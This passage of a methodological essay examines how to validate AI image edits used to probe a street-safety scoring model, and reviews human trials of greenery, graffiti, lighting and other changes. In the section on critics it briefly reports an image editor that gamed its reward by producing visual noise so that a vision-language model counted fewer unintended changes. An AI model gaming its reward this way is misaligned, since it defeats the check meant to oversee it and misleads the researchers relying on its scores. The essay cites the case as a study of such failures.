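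Researchers can test a critic on images for which they already know the correct verdict. They can give it a no-change re-render and list lane-marking repainting as the requested lever, so that any pass is an error. They can also brighten the sky in a good edit and check whether the critic flags the change. Huang and colleagues tested their validators similarly, by blurring edited regions or partly restoring the original.

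The retries make false passes more likely. If a critic passes 20% of faulty edits, and all five attempts at a lever are faulty, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

This assumes that the critic's mistakes are independent. If it rejects one version of a fault, it will probably reject similar versions, so the true figure may be lower.

The editor and critic may also miss the same errors, since the pilot's editor uses a vision-language model to interpret the photograph. Training the editor on the critic's judgments, as Tang and Law suggest, could make this worse. In one minimal-change experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded an editor only for avoiding unintended changes, as counted by a vision-language model. The editor learned to produce visual noise, and the count of unintended changes fell towards zero.

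A second critic from another company would help, as would people inspecting a sample of accepted edits. Direct pixel comparisons can catch what both overlook. For example, the preservation measure in *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) falls when the background has a colour offset, even if the target is correct. If many accepted edits fail these checks, and most of the score shift comes from those edits, the claimed effect is doubtful.

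### A scorer trained on real photographs

A safety model may respond to traces of image generation that neither people nor a critic would notice. In an extreme case, the predictions of Law and colleagues' tree model for redrawn photographs bore little relation to its predictions for the originals. They used an older generator, and current editors probably leave fewer traces.

*Falcon* (2026), a study of X-ray images, measures the distance between sets of images in a network's feature space. Two sets of real X-rays were 4.08 apart, while edited X-rays were 6.72 from real ones and X-rays with an object blanked out were 32.74 away. The edited images were much closer to real ones than the blanked images were, but still farther than real ones were from each other. For street photographs, the researcher could make the same comparison using the safety model's own features, where a difference is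 more likely to affect the score.

A more direct test is to repeat the edit with other image editors and safety models. If the planter raises the score when Qwen-Image-Edit adds it but not when another editor does, the first editor's drift is more likely the cause. A shift that appears in one safety model but not in another trained on the same votes may be a quirk of that model. If the models agreed, that would rule out such a quirk, but both could still have learned the same mistake from the votes.

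### Edits that were never scored

Discarding failed edits can change a lever's average score shift, or even reverse its sign. The pilot's average of −0.232 for lighting repair leaves out about 19 of the 27 proposed edits because they failed. If each of those had succeeded and raised the score by 0.5, the average over all 27 would have been about +0.28.

Researchers could finish the failed edits by hand or with a different editor to see whether the average shift changes. They should also score several accepted versions of each edit. The pilot kept only the first version that passed, so its results can't show how much the shift depends on the random noise.

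### Several edits of one scene

The pilot has about 3.5 accepted edits per scene, and the score shifts from edits of the same photograph may be correlated. To account for this kind of dependence, *ConserveEdit* tests averages for whole scenes, and Huang and colleagues resample edits of the same source image and instruction as a group. The equivalent for the pilot is to resample scenes, keeping all the edits of each scene together.

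Correlation between edits of the same scene probably wouldn't change the conclusion that the overall average shift is positive. If the published interval of +0.20 to +0.54 treated all 177 edits as independent, then in the worst case, where edits of the same scene always shift the score equally, the interval would widen to roughly +0.04 to +0.69, still above zero. Individual levers should be less affected, because the planner proposed different levers for each scene.

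Adding no-change controls would introduce a new source of shared error if all five edits of a street were compared with the same re-render, so each street needs several re-renders. More streets would reduce random error, but they wouldn't remove a constant offset, such as an editor raising every photograph's score by 0.40.

### A perfect edit measures only the model

If a city installed the planter, someone could take unedited photos of the street before and after, from the same spot and in the same light. If the second photo scored 0.25 higher, the model would be responding to the planter.

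An edit's score shift could pass every control described here even if people see no difference in safety. Take the imaginary network 4 + 2g from the SHAP section, which scores only greenery. Adding plants would raise its score, removing them would lower it again, and repainting a bin would leave it unchanged. Other networks trained on the same votes might show similar shifts. Yet people who cared only about upkeep would rate the street equally safe with or without the plants.

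## Whether people's judgements follow the edits

Years before Tang and Law's pilot, researchers in planning and criminology altered photographs of public places, often with programs such as Photoshop, and asked people to rate them. Their trials used different pictures from the pilot's but tested several of the same changes, including greenery, cleaning, graffiti removal and street lighting.

### How an image-based trial works

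The researchers photograph a place and make an altered version of the picture. A computer picks at random which version each participant sees, and the participant rates how safe the place looks without knowing whether the picture is the original. If r̄(x) is the average rating from people who saw the original and r̄(x′) is the average from people who saw the altered version, the effect of the change on people is

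r̄(x′) − r̄(x)

The human counterpart of the model's score shift is the difference between people's ratings of the original and edited images. Seeing one version doesn't affect how a network scores the other, but a person who has just seen the bare street will notice the new planter and may guess what the researchers hope to find. Showing each person only one version of a place avoids this problem, but then different people rate the two versions, and some people find every street frightening. Random assignment spreads those people across both groups, and any imbalance left by chance shrinks as the sample grows.

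Navarrete-Hernandez and Afarin (2023), in *The impact of nature-based solutions on perceptions of safety in public space*, ran a trial of this kind in Milan. They chose fifteen kinds of public space that earlier research had linked to fear, such as underpasses, car parks and abandoned land, and prepared four versions of each. The first was unaltered. The second was based on broken windows theory, the idea that visible neglect invites crime. The third was based on the "eyes on the street" idea that people feel safer where others can see them, and the fourth added plants.

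Each of the 494 participants rated one version of every place from 1 (not at all safe) to 10 (very safe). A line at the top of the screen told them to imagine walking alone and to think about being a victim of crime. The trial produced 7,410 ratings, or about 124 for each of the 60 pictures. Navarrete-Hernandez and Afarin then fitted a model of the form

rating = usual level for the place + effect of the change + rater's general tendency + error

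so that a frightening underpass or an anxious rater would not distort the estimated effect. Greenery raised ratings by 0.792 points, with a standard error of 0.076.

The paper lists the effects of the other two approaches as −0.631 and −0.548, although it describes every approach as raising perceived safety. The minus signs are probably misprints. Without them, the three effects average about 0.65, which matches the reported effect of +0.652 for all the changes together.

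Random assignment accounts for differences between raters, but it doesn't correct for flaws in the edits. Navarrete-Hernandez and Afarin matched cars, weather and light across versions of their pictures, but they did not include an irrelevant edit as a control. The standard error is small because many people rated the pictures, but the pictures covered only fifteen streets, so the average is less certain for other streets.

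### Greenery in Milan and Hong Kong

In Milan, the gain from plants was +1.23 in car parks, +1.01 beside railways and highways, +0.91 on abandoned land, +0.81 on streets and +0.76 at stations. Plants brought no significant gain in tunnels and underpasses or on bridges. Navarrete-Hernandez and Afarin suggest that people may discount plants where plants are unlikely to grow. Or an underpass may frighten people because they could be trapped there, and plants don't change that. On either account, people consider the setting, while a network that scores images higher for green pixels regardless of setting would also raise the score of a planted tunnel.

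The gain also rose with the amount of greenery. It was +0.585 where plants covered up to 10% of the picture, +1.252 for 11–20% and +1.930 for 21–45%. Each place in Milan had only one planted version, so these figures compare different places, unlike the test described earlier, in which a researcher adds one, two and then three planters to the same street. A tunnel may have had room for a few plants and a roadside for many, in which case the tunnel's small gain would be due partly to its being a tunnel. The computer randomised whether a person saw plants, but not how many. The pattern is what one would expect if more greenery made places look safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the average effect.

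Tang and Law suspect that their model follows a "more green = safer" rule. That suspicion is harder to interpret because people in Milan seem to have followed a similar rule. However, the Milan pictures showed only well-kept, conventional planting, and the researchers warn that wilder vegetation can frighten people. The trial therefore doesn't show how people would respond to a tall hedge along a footpath, or to a tree pruned to open up the view.

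An earlier study in Hong Kong did compare styles of planting. Jiang, Mak and colleagues (2018), in *From Broken Windows to Perceived Routine Activities*, photographed five alleys and used Photoshop to make fifteen altered versions of each. They asked 218 adults to rate the scenes from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe).

| Version of the alley | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.42 |
| Cleaned of litter, dirt and graffiti | 2.90 |
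| Cleaned, with plants | 3.29 |
| Cleaned, with a new use such as a café, shop or small park | 3.75 |

All the other versions used the cleaned alley as their background, so plants added 0.39 to the 0.48 gained by cleaning. After cleaning, the average was still just below the neutral midpoint of 3.

In Jiang and colleagues' study, neat, geometric planting on the walls scored 3.31 and looser, naturalistic planting scored 3.15. Adding plants on the ground raised the geometric version to 3.46 but the naturalistic version only to 3.23, which was not a significant change. If people had responded only to the quantity of greenery, both styles should have gained from the extra plants. Researchers could run a safety model on the same pictures to test whether its scores show the same difference.

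The highest ratings went to alleys with a new use. Geometric pocket parks averaged 4.25 and the two café designs 4.11 and 4.07, although an art gallery (3.27) and raised platforms (about 3.3) did no better than plants alone. Jiang and colleagues conclude that giving people a reason to spend time in an alley does more than improving its appearance. That may be right, but they also added human figures to the simulations to show how each space might be used, so the customers in the café pictures could account for part of the gain.

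The participants also had a good chance of noticing what had changed. Each rated 30 of the 80 pictures, which showed only five alleys, so a typical participant saw about six versions of each alley. Someone who has seen an alley dirty, clean and full of café tables can compare the versions, and may exaggerate the differences. The Milan trial avoids this problem because each person saw each place once.

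The largest gains in the Hong Kong results came from new uses, such as a café. These belong to the structural and social changes that Tang and Law left out of the pilot's list of levers, so a planner who worked only from that list would miss them.

### Walls, windows and graffiti

In *Building safer public spaces*, Navarrete-Hernandez, Vetro and Concha (2021) tested three changes on 104 people in London in 2018. Public toilets made no difference to perceived safety. Removing graffiti had a weak effect, and replacing solid walls had a strong one, especially for women. The Milan paper, which has the same first author, reports the London result for walls more narrowly, as significant only for women.

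Navarrete-Hernandez (2022), interviewed for the London School of Economics in *Unsafe in the city*, attributed both effects to a lack of people watching over the space. A passer-by beside a blank wall feels that nobody could see an attack or come to help. Graffiti gives the same impression, but less strongly.

A trial in Santiago casts some doubt on whether the result for walls generalises. Navarrete-Hernandez, Luneke and colleagues (2023), in *Planning for fear of crime reduction*, asked 100 people, nearly all residents of the deprived, high-crime neighbourhood of Marta Brunet, to rate pictures of its streets from 1 (not at all safe) to 10 (very safe). For each of ten proposed changes, participants saw either the current scene or an altered one, chosen at random. Adding windows to the blank walls of housing blocks had no significant effect. Redesigning the entrances to the blocks produced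 the largest gain, 4.93 points.

Some results depended on design details. Fencing off the housing raised ratings by 2.62 points if the fence had greenery on it, but a brick wall had no significant effect. Renovating the blocks in a detailed, modern style raised ratings by 2.72 points, while a plainer renovation did not raise them significantly. A researcher who tested only one picture of "a fence" or "a renovation" could have reached the wrong conclusion about the whole category. The pilot has the same risk because it kept one accepted picture for each lever on each street.

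Navarrete-Hernandez and colleagues describe the effects in Santiago as specific to gender, but the evidence is thin. Changes based on broken windows theory raised women's ratings by 2.76 points and men's by 1.54. The standard errors are about 0.55 each, so the difference of 1.22 has a standard error of roughly 0.78 and could be due to chance. In Milan, greenery had nearly the same effect on women (+0.83) as on men (+0.74). The best evidence that men and women respond differently to a particular change is the London result for walls, which comes from 104 people.

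*Graffiti and perceived neighborhood safety* (2018) describes a brain-imaging study in which participants rated photographs of neighbourhoods, some of which the researchers had altered by adding graffiti, surveillance cameras or framed public art. Every scene with graffiti had a lower average safety rating than every scene without it, a clearer effect than the London trial found for removing graffiti. This may be because graffiti is conspicuous when added to a clean scene, while a street that loses its tags may keep its cracked paving and blank walls. If so, a model's response to added graffiti would be a poor guide to the benefit of a cleaning programme.

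### Erasing people and vehicles

Inpainting has made it practical to run these experiments on many more scenes. *From Static to Dynamic* reports an experiment in which researchers erased all pedestrians and vehicles from 720 photographs of Dongguan, China. Forty people rated the scenes from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) for safety and five other qualities. They saw the originals and edited versions in separate sessions at least three days apart, and the researchers did not tell them that the same scenes would appear twice.

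The average safety rating rose from 2.788 to 2.888 and beauty from 2.592 to 2.738, while vibrancy fell from 2.928 to 2.561. The researchers then tested each scene separately, using eight people's ratings of its two versions. Safety ratings changed significantly (p < 0.1) in 104 of the 720 scenes. Chance alone would produce about 72 such scenes if the edits had no effect, so most of the 104 may be false positives.

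The direction of the changes is more informative. Chance alone should produce about 36 increases and 36 decreases, but the researchers found 82 and 22. This supports a small average gain in perceived safety, although nobody could say with confidence which streets gained.

A small average change can also hide opposite reactions. When the researchers tested each participant separately across all the scenes they had rated, safety ratings changed significantly (p < 0.05) for 17 of the 40, compared with about two expected by chance. Eleven rated the emptied streets safer and six rated them less safe. A model that gives each picture a single score can't represent both groups. The sample was also narrow, since most participants were students or staff in geographic information science.

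The researchers acknowledge that inpainting can leave traces, and people might have responded to those traces as well as to the missing cars. Random order and a three-day gap don't prevent this. Asking people to rate scenes in which the same tool had erased something unimportant would have helped to separate the two effects. Experiments with people therefore need control edits just as much as experiments with models do.

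This result may not conflict with the one from Hong Kong, where scenes with added people and activities looked safer, because the Dongguan edits probably removed a much larger area of vehicles than of people. Across the city's street-view images, vehicles covered 3.51% of the average picture and people 0.08%. Participants rated "safety" without any instruction to think about crime, so they may have thought that a street without cars was safer to cross, even if they would have preferred other people around when walking home.

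### Safe from crime or safe from traffic

The same ambiguity affects the pilot's repainted crosswalks and lane markings, since nobody told the Place Pulse voters which kind of safety to judge.

In *The Same Street, Different Safety Judgments*, Qin, Van de Weghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the framing of the question changes people's safety ratings. They collected 7,320 ratings from 61 people for 120 street-view images, half taken by day and half by night. The question was about either safety from crime or safety from traffic. Images received higher ratings when it was about crime, and the gap was wider for daytime images than for nighttime ones.

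A gap between the two questions doesn't by itself show that an edit would affect their ratings differently. People might rate every street one point lower for traffic, yet a fresh crosswalk could still raise both ratings equally. But Qin and colleagues found a wider gap by day than by night, which implies that ratings drop more from day to night under the crime question. As an invented example, if crime ratings averaged 7 by day and 5 by night, and traffic ratings 5.5 and 4.8, the gap would be 1.5 by day and 0.2 by night, and ratings would drop by 2 points for crime but only 0.7 for traffic. At least one visible difference between day and night scenes therefore matters more for one kind of safety than for the other.

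A crosswalk could easily be another. As a simplification, let w be the share of Place Pulse voters who had crime in mind, and suppose that the model learned the average of all the voters' preferences. The effect of an edit would then be

Δ = w × Δ(crime) + (1 − w) × Δ(traffic)

Suppose 60% of voters were thinking of crime and the rest of traffic. If repainting a crosswalk did nothing for safety from crime but added 1.5 points for safety from traffic, the score would rise by 0.6. A planner who wanted to reduce fear of crime would wrongly see repainting as promising. The same rise could also come entirely from voters thinking of crime, if fresh paint suggested to them that somebody looks after the street. The planner couldn't distinguish these cases using the score, even with a better image editor.

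An experiment could test whether fresh crosswalk markings make people feel safer from crime or only from traffic. Researchers would show people a street with either worn or fresh markings and ask about either crime or traffic, assigning both at random. If fresh paint raised the traffic ratings but left the crime ratings unchanged, the pilot's crosswalk result would have little to do with perceived safety as Tang and Law define it. Qin and colleagues' experiment makes this outcome more plausible, but it did not test crosswalks. The Milan and Santiago trials asked specifically about crime and included no road markings.

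### Streets after dark

Darkness affects people's judgements more than most of the changes that planners can make. *When daylight fades* (2025) randomly assigned people to see pictures of the same locations along a two-kilometre stretch of road in Sheffield, either by day or by night. Across 3,209 ratings from 160 people, perceived safety was 28% lower at night, a larger effect than that of any other environmental difference along the road. All the sociodemographic groups in the study felt less safe at night, but the size of the drop differed between men and women, and between people who did and did not worry about crime at night.

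A site's lighting affected ratings only in the night pictures. The pilot used only daytime photographs and found no clear effect of lighting repair, which is consistent with how people in Sheffield rated the daytime pictures.

The Sheffield trial also shows a limit of using daytime photographs to study fear. Commercial districts looked considerably safer than other areas at night, so a city's streets may rank differently after dark than they do by day. A model trained and tested on daytime images may therefore be unsuitable for a planner who mainly wants to help people who are afraid to walk home in the evening, even if it reproduces daytime judgements perfectly.

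### Comparing people with the model

Three of the pilot's levers have fairly close counterparts in trials with people.

| Change | Model's average score shift in the pilot | People's ratings of altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding greenery | Up | Up in Milan, Santiago and Hong Kong, but with no significant change in Milan's tunnels and underpasses or on its bridges |
| Removing graffiti | Up, from only four edits | Up weakly in London; adding graffiti lowered ratings in the brain-imaging study |
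| Improving lighting | Down, but not clearly different from zero | Up in Santiago; in Sheffield, lighting mattered only at night |

The table compares only directions because the sizes are on different scales. One point is a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5 but only a ninth of the distance from 1 to 10, and the model's score isn't a rating. Some of the human estimates are also imprecise. In Santiago, street trees raised ratings by 1.92 points and street lighting by 1.90, but each figure is based on fewer than 60 ratings, and the 95% intervals run from about 0.5 to 3.3.

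Agreement on greenery and graffiti is a weak test of the model, because nearly every change in these trials was an improvement that designers expected to work. Most of the changes did raise people's ratings, including all fifteen altered versions in Hong Kong. A model that gave any edited picture a higher score would therefore also agree with people on greenery and graffiti. The disagreement on lighting would be more informative if the pilot had used night scenes or had more than eight accepted edits.

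A good test needs changes that people reject or ignore. The trials include several, such as plants in an underpass, a brick wall around a housing block and extra naturalistic plants in an alley. The pictures and people's ratings of both versions already exist, so a researcher with access to them could run the safety model on every pair and calculate the score shifts. The 720 pairs from Dongguan would be especially useful because there are so many, even though each has only eight raters.

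If the model's shifts rose and fell with people's across the Milan scenes, with large gains in car parks and almost none in underpasses, that would be much better evidence than a matching sign. If the model instead gave its biggest gains to the pictures with the most added greenery, regardless of setting, Tang and Law's suspicion would be correct. The method would test the model rather than the image editor, since neither the Milan nor the Hong Kong pictures came from Qwen-Image-Edit.

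### A forced-choice test of the edits

Tang and Law's planned study would test the pilot's edits by showing people each edited image beside the original. Participants would have to pick the one that looks safer, which is called a forced choice. The task resembles Place Pulse's, except that both pictures show the same street.

The result for each edit is the share of people who choose the edited picture, which should be about 50% if the edit makes no difference. With 100 participants, the standard error is five percentage points, so 62% would be fairly convincing evidence of an improvement, but 55% would not. Reliably detecting a true preference of 55% for a single edit would take about 780 people. A researcher could test whether the model's predictions are correct overall with far fewer people per edit, because that test pools the evidence from many streets.

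People may also choose an edited picture because the editor made the whole scene prettier, so a re-render without the edit is a better baseline than the original photograph. If 62% of people prefer the picture with an added planter to the original, but only 51% prefer it to the re-render, the planter probably contributed very little to their preference.

Researchers would also need to test edits that the model scored as neutral or harmful. If people preferred 60% of the edits on Tang and Law's shortlist, they might prefer 60% of these others too, in which case a planner could do as well by picking edits at random. A useful sample would include the pruned trees and the streets with fewer signs, since the model's scores contradicted design theory on both.

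When pictures are shown side by side, a repainted crosswalk is easy to spot, and participants may choose it because they realise the study is about it. On a real walk, they might not notice the paint. The Milan design avoids this problem but needs more people, because differences between raters add noise. A sensible compromise would be to use forced choices to find the edits that people clearly prefer, then test those in a trial where each person sees only one version of a street.

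Researchers should also tell participants whether the question is about crime or traffic. If they ask only which street looks safer and participants choose the one with the repainted crosswalk, that choice will be as ambiguous as the change in the model's score.

### From the picture to the street

Even a convincing trial with pictures doesn't show how residents would feel if the city made the change. Navarrete-Hernandez and Afarin argue that ratings of images give a lower bound on real emotions, because an unsafe place is more frightening in person than on a screen. That is probably true of fear as a whole, but it doesn't follow that each visible detail has a bigger effect in person.

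*Effects of signals of disorder on fear of crime* (2012) compared a real neighbourhood with a virtual copy. Signs of disorder made people concerned for their safety in the virtual copy when it was silent, but not when it had realistic sound, and not in the real neighbourhood. The paper concludes that people pay more attention to details in a virtual environment than in reality. Street photographs are also silent, so they may exaggerate the benefit of removing litter or graffiti, even if they understate how frightening the street is.

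Lighting gave a different result in virtual reality than in Santiago's pictures. In *Neighborhood crime reduction interventions and perceived livability*, McClanahan, Sergiou and colleagues (2024) had people explore a virtual neighbourhood with dark, isolated areas. *Virtual reality study finds that environmental interventions may not reduce fear* (2024) reports that increased street lighting did not change their fear of crime. Images of watching eyes, which can discourage offenders, made them more afraid. McClanahan found the lighting result surprising given earlier research and suggests that light may help only under certain conditions. One difference is that participants in Santiago judged a single view, while someone exploring a neighbourhood may still have to walk from a lit street into an alley.

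There is strong evidence that substantial changes to real places can reduce fear. In Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned 541 vacant lots to restoration or a control group and followed the results for 38 months. According to *Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land* (2018), people near the restored lots reported 57.8% fewer safety concerns when going outside their homes, and perceived 36.8% less crime and 39.3% less vandalism.

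The places in the trial changed socially as well as visually. Residents near the restored lots used outdoor spaces for relaxing and socialising 75.7% more, and in neighbourhoods below the poverty line, recorded crime fell by 13.3% and gun violence by 29.1%. Residents' fear may have fallen partly because neighbours were outside or because they heard fewer gunshots. Ratings of a photograph could predict whether people would like the look of a restored lot, but the raters would not have lived beside it for three years and experienced these other changes.
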